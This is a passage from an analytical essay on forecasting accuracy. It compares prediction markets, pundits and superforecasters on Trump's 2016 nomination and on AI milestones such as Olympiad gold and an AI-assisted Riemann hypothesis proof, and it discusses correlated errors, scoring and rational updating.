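These rules would have hurt people betting against Trump more than people betting on him. At a price of 10 cents, the maximum bet on Trump would have earned about $6,500 after fees if he won. The maximum bet against him, at 90 cents, would have earned about $38 after fees if he lost. The fees therefore discouraged betting against long shots, which should have made Trump's price too high, so they cannot explain why it was so low.

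Wood replied to Bier that prices at large foreign bookmakers and in the small US markets had a correlation above 0.9. His 2016 prices also came from overseas bookmakers, which made the same mistake even though the US limits did not cover them. This is a good answer to the claim about limits, but it does little against the claim about shared stories, because prices would also agree closely if bettors in London and New York were all reading the same American commentators.

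Schmitz and Rothschild examined individual trades and found that early betting was thin. The Republican Iowa market had 4,452 traders, who risked an average of $122 each, and 72% of them held a position until the end. On September 1, 2015, traders exchanged 1,894 shares, compared with 1.6 million on the final day, and 99% of all trading came after that date. The summer prices therefore reflected very few decisions. The traders who did best understood how the exchange worked and found the cheapest way to place a given bet, which mattered more than how much money they had or whether they traded in and out as the news changed.

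PredictIt's customers also had a lot in common. Most were men aged from 20 to their late thirties, and users in their twenties made 52% of the trades in data that PredictIt gave The Daily Beast.

### How many opinions a consensus contains

A simple formula shows roughly how much shared sources matter. If *n* equally good forecasters make errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average forecast is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. At *r* = 0, knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help you predict another's, and at *r* = 1, they all make the same error.

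| Correlation between errors | 30 commentators are worth | 4,452 traders are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4,452 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding forecasters helps little when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, no crowd is more accurate than two independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the correlation for 2015, but it was probably high, because many of the commentators relied on the same theory and the same short list of failed insurgents.

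A market can do better than a simple average of forecasts because one person with independent evidence and enough money can move the price. In 2015 that evidence was publicly available in polls of voters' preferences, while most commentary was about what other commentators expected voters to do. A bettor who averaged Trump's polling lead with one pundit's opinion had more information than someone who averaged the opinions of thirty pundits.

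### Bets on AI and mathematics

There are few usable markets on AI capabilities. A study of the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, published in Asterisk (2026), found only a few dozen AI markets, with about $25 million in trading, compared with $3.8 billion in markets on wars, epidemics and similar risks. Many of the AI contracts were bets on which company would have the top-rated model on a certain date, which are little help in predicting a capability jump. The study found that heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more, so thin trading matters most for distant milestones.

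The best-documented case is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned their disagreement into a market, where 2,900 people bet play money. Before the 2025 contest, its price was 45% at one point and 85% at another. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that in July, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said the result surprised even many of its own researchers.

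Other contracts on the same contest had the opposite result. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a system that the public could use, and it resolved to "No" on July 29. Polymarket's version attracted 929 traders and $1 million. Its rules relied on two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad, to declare a winner. The data site Struct shows its last trades at a tenth of a cent for "Yes", a price that was a very poor guide to AI's mathematical ability.

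The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is a harder test. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the company's Claude model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that computer programs had checked every step.

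Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a much longer wait. In 2025, the median forecast from 65 of them on *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) was April 2044. They gave a 25% chance of a solution by June 2030. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, it implies roughly 7% by November 2026, similar to Silver's early figures for Trump, and one proof cannot show that this estimate was wrong.

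The later forecasts are harder to defend. On October 6, OpenAI published an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through it, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering". Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) notes that the median Metaculus forecast was still 2035 a few days before the full proof, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier.

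This looks like underreaction, but some of it came from how Metaculus works. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date. The median had been in the 2040s as recently as July, so active forecasters had probably moved further than the published figure. Mowshowitz doubted that even they expected anything like 2026.

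Play-money bettors came closer, with very little at stake. In mid-2026, Manifold users gave AI a 42% chance of settling the hypothesis before 2035, according to the tracking site Coinrithm, which counted 85 forecasters.

Until then, betting against AI had worked, as betting against insurgents had before 2016. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance to an AI solution before July 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. On Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, 178 traders put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 1%. Both forecasts favoured the correct outcome, but neither was much evidence about 2026.

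Mowshowitz quotes a report that, after the proof, the price of a Kalshi contract on another Millennium problem, P versus NP, rose from 5% to above 50% within about a week. The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and the contract was on whether it would be resolved before 2028. The odds rose more than nineteenfold. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction but thought the old price had been too low. He had not known the market existed, so it may have had few traders to correct the price.

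### Distant deadlines and disputed wording

A contract that pays in nine years ties up the buyer's money until then. If savings earn 4% a year, $1 becomes $1.42 over that time, so a bet has to return more than that on average to be worth making. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 58 cents. Someone who gives the event a 70% chance has no reason to buy it, because the contract would pay 70 cents on average, while 58 cents in savings would grow to 83 cents. The table shows which beliefs give a new bettor no reason to buy or bet against the contract.

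| Time until payment | Beliefs that give no reason to bet at 58 cents |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% to 60% |
| 5 years | 49% to 71% |
| 9 years | 40% to 83% |

Prices for distant AI milestones are therefore much less precise than prices for a nomination less than a year away, even when traders are careful. An exchange can make them more precise by paying interest on the money it holds. On Manifold, one trader placing a large order on the IMO market welcomed the return of loans, which let people use their money again before a question closes.

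Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed prices from before the Riemann proof, when the contract cost 58 cents for an award before 2035 and 3 cents for one before 2027. It pays only if the Clay Institute officially announces an award. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved another of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids, in September, but that OpenAI would not seek the prize. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will withhold its $1 million until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. A bettor who predicted both breakthroughs could therefore still be waiting for payment.

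The price of this contract combines the chance that AI solves a problem with the chance that a committee recognises the solution in time. If a forecaster thought a proof before 2027 had a 20% chance, and an award by then had a 15% chance given a proof, the right price would be 3 cents. Contracts on AI laws have a similar weakness. Wording causes disputes even over events that millions of people watch. The law firm Steptoe describes a Kalshi market, with $47.3 million in trades, on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during another singer's show, and traders disagreed about whether that counted.

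Prices on AI events could have one advantage over the 2015 prices on the nomination, because employees of an AI company may know about a result before it becomes public. If they bet on it, the price will move early. Nobody had such advance knowledge of how Republicans would vote. Exchanges already face suspicions of insider betting, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) describes well-timed wagers from newly created accounts before a ceasefire. Forecasts of the Riemann proof provided no such early signal. The best-known one was on Metaculus, which does not take bets, so anyone who knew about the proof could not have profited there.

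## Tournaments with scored forecasts

Betting prices rarely show what any one trader believed, but in a forecasting tournament each participant posts dated probabilities. The organisers score each one after the event, usually with the Brier score. The scores make it possible to compare generalists, who forecast well on many subjects, with specialists who know one subject in depth.

The strongest evidence for the generalists comes from a tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, had several university teams forecast events abroad. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and its most accurate members became the first superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts by 25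 or 30%, although the analysts had classified information. AI Impacts interprets such figures as the percentage by which the Brier score was lower. The questions left out US politics, so the project's success did not show that the same skill would work on a presidential primary.

### An election tournament open to anyone

According to Penn Today's *Penn-trained ‘Superforecasters’ Outpredict Pundits in 2016 Elections*, two Washington Post columnists approached Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. The company set up an election tournament with The Monkey Cage, a political science blog that the Post then hosted. Anyone could enter, according to Good Authority's *Think you can predict the election*, and the first questions covered the Iowa caucuses, the New Hampshire primary and the two nominations.

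Beckwith (2016), in *What Can Data from Good Judgment Open Tell Us*, counted 8,359 participants and 45 questions, some of them on races for Congress and governor. Just before each result came in, the crowd gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 27 of 42 questions.

Most participants were members of the public, so the crowd's forecasts should not be mistaken for those of superforecasters. The crowd also read the same sources as the commentators. Almost 54% of the links in participants' comments led to one of eight websites, most often FiveThirtyEight, Silver's site. As with the bettors, thousands of people using the same sources may provide only a few independent opinions.

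The tournament opened on January 21, 2016, eleven days before Iowa voted. Good Judgment Open's *Which Republican presidential candidate will win the Iowa caucuses on 1 February* (2016) drew 1,584 forecasters, whose final forecast gave Trump 49%, Cruz 34% and Rubio 12%. Cruz won, and PredictIt's traders had also wrongly favored Trump, with more confidence than the forecasters.

The site had also been running a simpler question since September, Good Judgment Open's *Will Donald Trump win Iowa's Republican caucus* (2015), on which the final forecast was only 30%. The organisers kept both questions open partly to see whether the wording changed people's answers. We can't tell from the final figures whether it did, because the simpler question closed at 9 p.m. in Iowa, two hours after the caucuses began, and late forecasters may have seen early results.

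By Super Tuesday, March 1, when eleven states voted, The Monkey Cage had data on 350 people who had answered two related questions since February 11. According to Good Authority, which has the blog's archive, their median forecast gave Trump an 85% chance of leading in delegates after that day's voting but only a 60% chance of winning the nomination, with Rubio at 25%. Prediction markets had Trump at 81%.

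The two medians imply at most a 71% chance (60 ÷ 85) that Trump would win the nomination if he led on Super Tuesday, because any chance of winning it without leading that day would lower the figure. So these forecasters still saw a substantial risk that he would lose even if the voting went well for him. One reason was the median 15% chance they gave to no candidate having enough delegates to win the convention's first vote. Cruz was still trying to bring that about in April, so 15% was defensible. Trump's nomination favours the markets' 81% over the crowd's 60% by a likelihood ratio of 1.35.

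The 85% also depended on whose forecasts were counted. Good Judgment Open's *After the Super Tuesday primaries* (2016) gives the whole crowd's final forecast for the same question as 57% for Trump, 23% for Cruz and 20% for Rubio.

### How early anyone favoured Trump

By March, Trump had won three of the first four contests, so a forecast in his favour was no longer impressive. Forecasts made before the voting are a much better test of skill. Tetlock told the radio programme On the Media that some people had given Trump perhaps a 5% or 10% chance in the summer of 2015. He thought very few forecasters could have predicted the nomination that early, and that it was fairer to judge them by how quickly they changed their minds.

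Political insiders changed their forecasts late. The pollster Geoff Garin asked the same 160 insiders twice who would win the nomination (Goddard, 2016, *Majority of Insiders See Trump Winning Nomination*). At the end of October, 69% named Rubio and 8% named Trump, but in late January, 18% named Rubio and 59% named Trump. Princeton's Center for the Study of Democratic Politics ran a forecasting contest with a deadline of January 2, and Wang, who won, published the entries. Of the 69 entrants, 40 picked Rubio and eight picked Trump.

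| Date | Who | Figure for Trump | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2015 | 160 political insiders | 8% | Share naming him |
| November 18 | Jean-Pierre Beugoms, superforecaster | 68% | Probability |
| November | Silver | Well under 20% | Probability |
| Late December | 69 Princeton entrants | 12% | Share naming him |
| Mid-January 2016 | Betfair bettors | 35% | Probability |
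| Late January | The same 160 insiders | 59% | Share naming him |
| March 1 | 350 Good Judgment forecasters | 60% | Median probability |
| March 1 | Prediction markets | 81% | Probability |

The insiders' figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so they probably exaggerate how much the insiders changed their minds. If every insider had moved from giving Rubio a 40% chance and Trump 35% to the reverse, the share naming Trump would have gone from zero to 100%. The insiders were clearly slow to change their minds, but these figures don't show how confident they were in Rubio.

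The public evidence that skilled generalists favoured Trump early comes only from Beugoms, the one forecaster in the table who did so before January. Penn Today credits the superforecasters collectively with predicting Trump's staying power, but gives no date or number. Good Judgment Open's *Who will win the Republican Party nomination for the US presidential election* (2015) opened on November 17 and attracted 3,092 forecasters, but its page now shows only the final forecast, 100%, from after the convention nominated Trump.

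### One superforecaster's case for Trump

Beugoms was a doctoral student in history at Temple University who had kept score of his own forecasts against pundits' since the 1990s. He joined the Good Judgment Project partway through its first year and still finished second in a group of about 270, he told Good Judgment. In the autumn of 2015 he decided to check every reason commentators gave for ruling Trump out. He told Penn Today that some were wrong, others were incomplete, and none applied to Trump.

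He posted his reasoning on Good Judgment Open on the day that Bobby Jindal, the governor of Louisiana, left the race. Several of his points meet common objections to Trump's chances:

| Reason to doubt Trump | What Beugoms wrote in November 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents fade | Trump had led the national polls for over 100 days | He was still leading in January |
| He lacked the party's money and help | He had a fortune, a famous name and great skill with the media | He won without party leaders' endorsements |
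| The party would settle on Rubio | Rubio had to win an early state, and New Hampshire was his only chance | Rubio lost there and left on March 15 |
| The convention would stop him | A deadlocked convention was a "once in a century" event | Trump had a majority by late May |

Beugoms mostly accepted the objection that Republicans did not nominate people who had never worked in government. He could find only one exception, the businessman Wendell Willkie in 1940. Willkie is a weak precedent because convention delegates chose him three decades before primaries took over the process. But Beugoms gave the objection little weight and relied mostly on national and early-state polls. Trump led in all four early states Beugoms mentioned.

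Much of the detail in Beugoms's analysis was wrong. He thought Ben Carson, a retired surgeon, had an excellent chance of winning Iowa, but Carson never won a state. He expected Kasich to lose badly in New Hampshire and drop out, but Kasich came second there. He gave Cruz, the eventual runner-up, a 2% chance of the nomination, the same figure that Silver had given Trump in August. Another participant wrote that the analysis had persuaded him to raise his own forecast for Trump, but that Beugoms was underrating Cruz. Beugoms agreed and raised Cruz's chance by a few points.

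His 68% still compares very well with other forecasts from the same month. Silver's figure was under 20%, so Beugoms gave the actual outcome more than three times the probability that Silver did. But the comparison deserves less weight because of how Beugoms's forecast became known. IBTimes UK's *Just-world bias has twisted media coverage of the Donald Trump campaign* publicised it just after Super Tuesday, when Trump was winning. If superforecasters' estimates in November had ranged from 10% to 70%, a journalist looking back in March would naturally have quoted someone near the top.

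Tetlock told On the Media about a similar problem with pundits. Those who constantly make bold predictions will sometimes be right, and broadcasters will then present them as prophets. Beugoms deserves more credit than that, since he had a scored record on many other questions before 2015. Yet even very good records include bad misses. He says he did poorly on the 2019 British general election, where he relied on polls because he knew little about the marginal seats. Grant (2024), an organisational psychologist, describes a superforecaster who anticipated Trump's rise in 2015 but gave Kamala Harris an 87% chance of winning on the day she lost to him in 2024.

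IBTimes UK also suggests why a scored tournament could improve on newspaper columns even if its participants are no smarter than the columnists. The writer, a tournament participant, suspected that some pundits were trying to influence the race by declaring Trump finished, and that others could not bear to think voters would choose him. Milbank's confidence that Americans were better than Trump is an example. A columnist who mixes hopes with predictions faces little penalty, but a tournament participant who does so tends to get a worse Brier score. Scoring may not remove the hopes, however. Beckwith looked at twelve questions that set Democrats against Republicans, and on nine of them participants wrote more cheerfully when raising the Democrats' chances.

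### The 2022 tournament on long-term risks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons forecast the answers to 172 questions and tried to persuade one another, partly so that the organisers could see whether opposing views would converge. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

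Three of those questions were about AI benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

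| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, since even the experts gave each outcome less than an even chance. But the experts did better on all four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in their favour, which overstates the evidence because the questions weren't independent. A forecaster who believed in 2022 that language models would soon stall would have been wrong on all four for the same reason, much as Silver's single belief about Republicans lowered his odds at six stages. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between the 2 or 4 to 1 from a single question and 65 to 1.

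Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the difference between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

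The superforecasters made up the ground on other subjects, including clean energy, where both groups expected too much:

| Outcome in 2024 | What happened | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and clean energy, but were closer to the truth only in AI. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters did not. Or experts may tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to be the field where optimism was more accurate. The four AI outcomes can't show which explanation is right, because the experts would be expected to do better on them in either case.

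Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. A rule that succeeds for those reasons would help little in forecasting a jump in AI capability.

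The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on the distant future to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the risks up to 2100 were all close to zero. The results therefore support neither people who worry about AI catastrophe nor people who dismiss it.

One question due to resolve in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, which is almost no evidence about which forecast was better, as with the dismissals of Trump.

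### Four forecasts of Olympiad gold

The Olympiad question is the easiest to compare with forecasts made outside the tournament. Christiano gave odds of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16% while arguing about whether AI would improve gradually, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps. Christiano's figure nearly matched the domain experts' 8.6%.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score after the gold |
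|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

The gold favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by two to one, and over the superforecasters' by about seven to one. It is weaker evidence about whether AI progress is sudden or steady, which was the subject of their argument, because AI could have reached gold through a sudden leap or through a steady trend that was faster than Christiano had thought. METR's measurements since then look more like a fast trend. Yudkowsky's forecast was the best of the four, but it still put the chance of gold below 50%.

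The four forecasters also disagreed less than the ratios suggest. All of them expected that AI would not win gold by 2025, and any of them could have defended that expectation until July 2025. It proved wrong, but the difference between 2% and 16% would still have been very useful to a reader deciding whether to prepare for a gold.

### What kind of question forecasters miss

An earlier contest suggests that the choice of questions explains part of these results. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, but this was offset by their overestimates of growth in computing power and in the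 number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though not by enough to rule out chance.

Prieto thought this could mean that AI was advancing quickly on well-defined tests while its effects in the world lagged behind. He was rightly cautious about that conclusion. One of the computing questions was mostly about supercomputers, which scientists use for simulations more than for training AI. Counts of new papers depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before, or very soon after, ChatGPT became popular.

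The forecasters also did worse on these questions than Metaculus forecasters usually do. They scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all similar questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and zero is no better than giving every outcome the same probability. Questions that closed two years ahead were no harder than those that closed less than a year ahead, and having more forecasters didn't improve the scores.

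Forecasters had already been underestimating results on the kind of AI benchmarks that the 2022 tournament asked about. If the organisers had asked only about chip production and paper counts, the superforecasters' caution might well have seemed wise.

### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In its fifth wave, published on February 23, 2026, the panel estimated when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. ForecastBench scores AI systems' forecasts against a set that superforecasters made in 2024.

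The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters had been the most sceptical group about AI in 2022, but now expected the milestone soonest. In a blog post, the institute called them the most "bullish" group on this question.

Good Judgment disagreed in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, pointing out that the full report also described doubts about what the milestone would mean, and that superforecasters were among those who raised them most clearly. Many of ForecastBench's questions concern weather, sport or financial prices, where computers with plenty of data have an advantage. The human forecasts come from a single session in 2024, and the AI systems now receive different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It also tests several AI systems every two weeks,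 and one of them could pass by luck.

A system slightly worse than the superforecasters could still beat their score by luck. If it has a 2% chance of doing so in any one test, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in fifty independent tests, about two years' worth. Real tests share questions, so the true figure would be lower, but a forecaster who expects many attempts should still choose an earlier date for the first win.

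Good Judgment's central objection is right. A superforecaster who answers "2028" is predicting a score on a benchmark, and can consistently believe that AI will still be worse than people at judging a war or an election. Good Judgment does have a commercial reason to play down the milestone, since it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies. It is also a little unfair to the blog post, which did say that people debated the achievement's significance. At the time, superforecasters led on ForecastBench. On questions taken from prediction markets, their error was 0.40, about a third smaller than the closest AI system's 0.59.

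### Why generalists did worse on AI

Generalists appear to have beaten insiders in 2016 and lost to specialists on AI, but the evidence for both results is limited. In 2016 Beugoms had the early success, while the larger crowd was late and trailed the markets. On AI, the specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on four related outcomes but tied with them over the whole tournament. The superforecasters' larger errors on all four outcomes still need explaining.

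Habitual scepticism is the most obvious possible explanation for the superforecasters' misses on AI. They usually start from how often something has happened before and make small adjustments. This worked well for hydrogen and carbon capture but badly for AI. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument also gave its final steps much lower probabilities than he did.

A forecaster who expects little to change still has to decide what will stay the same, so scepticism about change does not explain the 2016 forecasts. In November 2015, a forecaster who expected the polls to hold would have picked Trump, while one who expected the party to keep choosing candidates its leaders liked would have picked Rubio. Beugoms made the first assumption and most insiders made the second. AI forecasters in 2022 had a similar choice. They could expect scores to stay roughly where they were or to keep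 improving at the same rate, and only the second assumption would have prepared them for what followed.

Forecasters in 2022 also had less data. Researchers had released MMLU in 2020 and the other two benchmarks in 2021, so even the longest record covered about two years, and METR did not publish its time-horizon trend until 2025. Beugoms had more than a hundred days of national polls and polls from four early states. The ForecastBench result fits this explanation, since superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts once they had a regularly updated series to study. However, that result comes from a single question about the superforecasters' own work, where they are the specialists.

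Future tournaments can test this explanation. If short records were the main problem, superforecasters should now do about as well as AI experts on questions with several years of data, but still do worse on questions about abilities that nobody has measured for long. If the problem was habitual scepticism, they should still do worse on both.

The direction of specialists' bias may matter more than how much they know. Party insiders in 2015 overrated the party's power, and clean-energy experts overrated the progress of clean energy, so outsiders could do better by discounting what these specialists said. AI experts probably also leaned toward overrating their field, but AI progressed so quickly that their forecasts were still too low. A forecaster who had learned from 2016 to discount insiders would have made less accurate forecasts about AI.

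Averaging the two groups' Olympiad forecasts would not have solved the problem either. The average is 5.5%, which is better than the superforecasters' forecast but worse than the experts'. Both groups' forecasts were too low, so their errors could not cancel out.

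## Forecasters' own accounts of their errors

Tournament scores measure the size of an error but not its cause. In the spring of 2016, several people who had dismissed Trump tried to explain their errors, and AI forecasters have published similar accounts while revising their dates for AGI.

### What Silver, Cohn and Wang concluded

Silver explained himself three times in just over two months, and he put most of the blame on his own method only the last time. The first explanation came on March 12, 2016, when Trump was leading but far from a majority of delegates. In *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver* (Darrow, 2016), Silver named three assumptions behind his early thinking. He had thought heavy television coverage was inflating Trump's support, but most Trump voters said in exit polls that they had backed him early on. He had grouped Trump with candidates such as Pat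 Buchanan and Ron Paul, whose support stalls at 20 to 30%. He had also expected the Republican establishment to stop Trump, but it was too disorganised to do much.

In early May, after Cruz withdrew, Silver conceded that he had got the race wrong but mostly blamed factors outside his control. Two weeks later he wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky," as Business Insider reported. He now thought his big mistake was basing his early odds on educated guesses instead of a statistical model. Morris reports that Silver called them "subjective odds" and had not built a model because the modern nomination system began only in 1972 and the data were patchy.

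Morris doubted that a model fitted to so little data would have done much better. The range of estimates based on past races supports that doubt, since Trump's chances in December came out anywhere from 10% to 71% depending on which cases a forecaster counted. But a model fixes in advance how much each new poll will count. Silver had no such rule, so every month he could decide again that the polls did not yet matter.

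Nate Cohn of The Upshot, the New York Times's data-journalism section, wrote his own account that May. According to *Nate Cohn, Nate Silver describe how they misread Donald Trump*, he admitted to bad assumptions and misread data, and concluded, "We were just overconfident." Most of his explanations concerned the race itself. Forecasters could have known about many of them before anyone voted:

| Cohn's explanation | When forecasters could have known |
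|---|---|
| In a crowded field, candidates attacked their closest rivals and left Trump alone | Summer 2015 |
| Democratic-style delegate rules would have denied Trump an early victory | 2015, from the published rules |
| Free media coverage made up for his limited campaign resources | Autumn 2015 |
| Republican leaders never firmly denounced him | Gradually, by the end of 2015 |
| Kasich blocked other mainstream candidates, leaving Cruz as the only rival | February and March 2016 |

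Only the last of these is mainly luck, and Cohn called it a lucky break for Trump. He also thought he had been right that Cruz had too little appeal beyond very conservative voters to win. But somebody had to win, so a forecaster who ruled out Cruz and saw the mainstream candidates splitting their vote should have raised Trump's odds. Cohn's account suggests that he didn't raise them enough.

Wang argued that the data had not failed, because the polls had long pointed to Trump and analysts had overridden them. He blamed *motivated reasoning*, the habit of rejecting evidence because its conclusion is unwelcome, and complained on the Princeton Election Consortium site that FiveThirtyEight had retreated from its six stages "gradually and grudgingly". He also thought commercial news sites' need for suspense had led them to exaggerate Cruz's chances in Indiana. That motive cannot explain the 2%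 estimate in August, when a surprising front-runner would have made the better story.

Wang was well placed to criticise, because he had written on January 22, before any vote, that Trump's nomination "seems probable". His criticism applies mainly to the winter forecasts and hardly to the August one, since he thought analysts could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July and January. He also admitted that his readers had stopped him from picking evidence selectively in 2016. Relying on polls protected him from error only briefly, and it made him far too confident that Hillary Clinton would win that November.

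### Whether the early believers were good or lucky

Silver defended himself partly by saying that few people had predicted Trump's rise. Besides Ornstein and Krugman, Wang named two Vox writers who had predicted it, Matt Yglesias and Andrew Prokop, and Prokop had done so as early as September 2015. One of Wang's readers complained that Silver had made the early believers look like cranks by linking instead to a list of television hosts and entertainers, including the radio host Howard Stern.

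Being right does not show that a person's reasons were good. If a thousand commentators had each picked one of the seventeen candidates at random, about sixty would have picked Trump. The Week's *Why 2016 made a mockery of Nate Silver* describes a group of jokers on Twitter who made predictions in 31 primaries that Silver considered too close to call, and beat him on the Democratic upset in Indiana.

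Ornstein had a better claim than the jokers because he had a real reason before Trump ran. Since 2012, he and the political scientist Thomas Mann had argued that the Republican Party had become an insurgent force. But that was just as true in 2012, when Republicans nominated Romney, so it was not enough to predict an outsider's win. Polls alone are not enough either, since Giuliani and Clinton led in the autumn of 2007 and both lost their nominations.

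A commenter on Wang's January post, writing before the first vote, combined the polls with three other observations: the establishment candidates were blocking one another, Trump was drawing huge crowds in the South, and he had come through a hostile debate on Fox News unharmed. Cohn made the same point about the establishment candidates in May. The commenter thought polls that early were of little use unless someone also judged whether the party could resist the front-runner. This reasoning fits 2007 and 2012 as well as 2016, which makes it better evidence of skill than a correct pick.

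### What a confession can show

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that it had been easy to predict. Walker (2016), in *The Perils of Political Forecasting*, demonstrated it by writing the case that someone could have made for Trump in June 2015. He argued that Republican voters were discontented, famous people often succeed in politics, and party leaders could no longer control even Congress. The case sounds convincing, but Walker noted that he had written nothing like it at the time. He had assumed that most people found Trump as ridiculous as he did, and that party leaders would defend the nomination.

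Post-mortems like these also come only from people who missed. If Trump had lost, nobody would have revised the 2%, although the method behind it would have been just as careless. The Intercept observed that pundits who owed the public an explanation for being wrong would have expected to be credited as visionaries if they had been right. Readers therefore see only the cases in which scepticism failed, not those in which the same scepticism succeeded. Any forecaster would conclude from such a sample that people should be less sceptical.

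Forecasters' own accounts are no better at separating one cause from another. The Intercept argued that influential journalists live very differently from most voters and so failed to detect their anger. Azari thought political scientists had misjudged a few party leaders more than they had misjudged the voters. Walker admitted to both mistakes, and we can't tell from one outcome which mattered more. These accounts can reliably show what a forecaster was assuming, which is why Silver's March talk is useful.

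### Testing for underreaction

The forecasts can be tested without relying on anyone's memory. A rational forecast equals the average of the forecasts it might later become. If Silver had expected in August to be saying 12% by January, he should have said 12% in August. Good forecasts can change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

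Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used this property to work out how much a forecast should move. They measured *movement* by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measured *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. When a forecast moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

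(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

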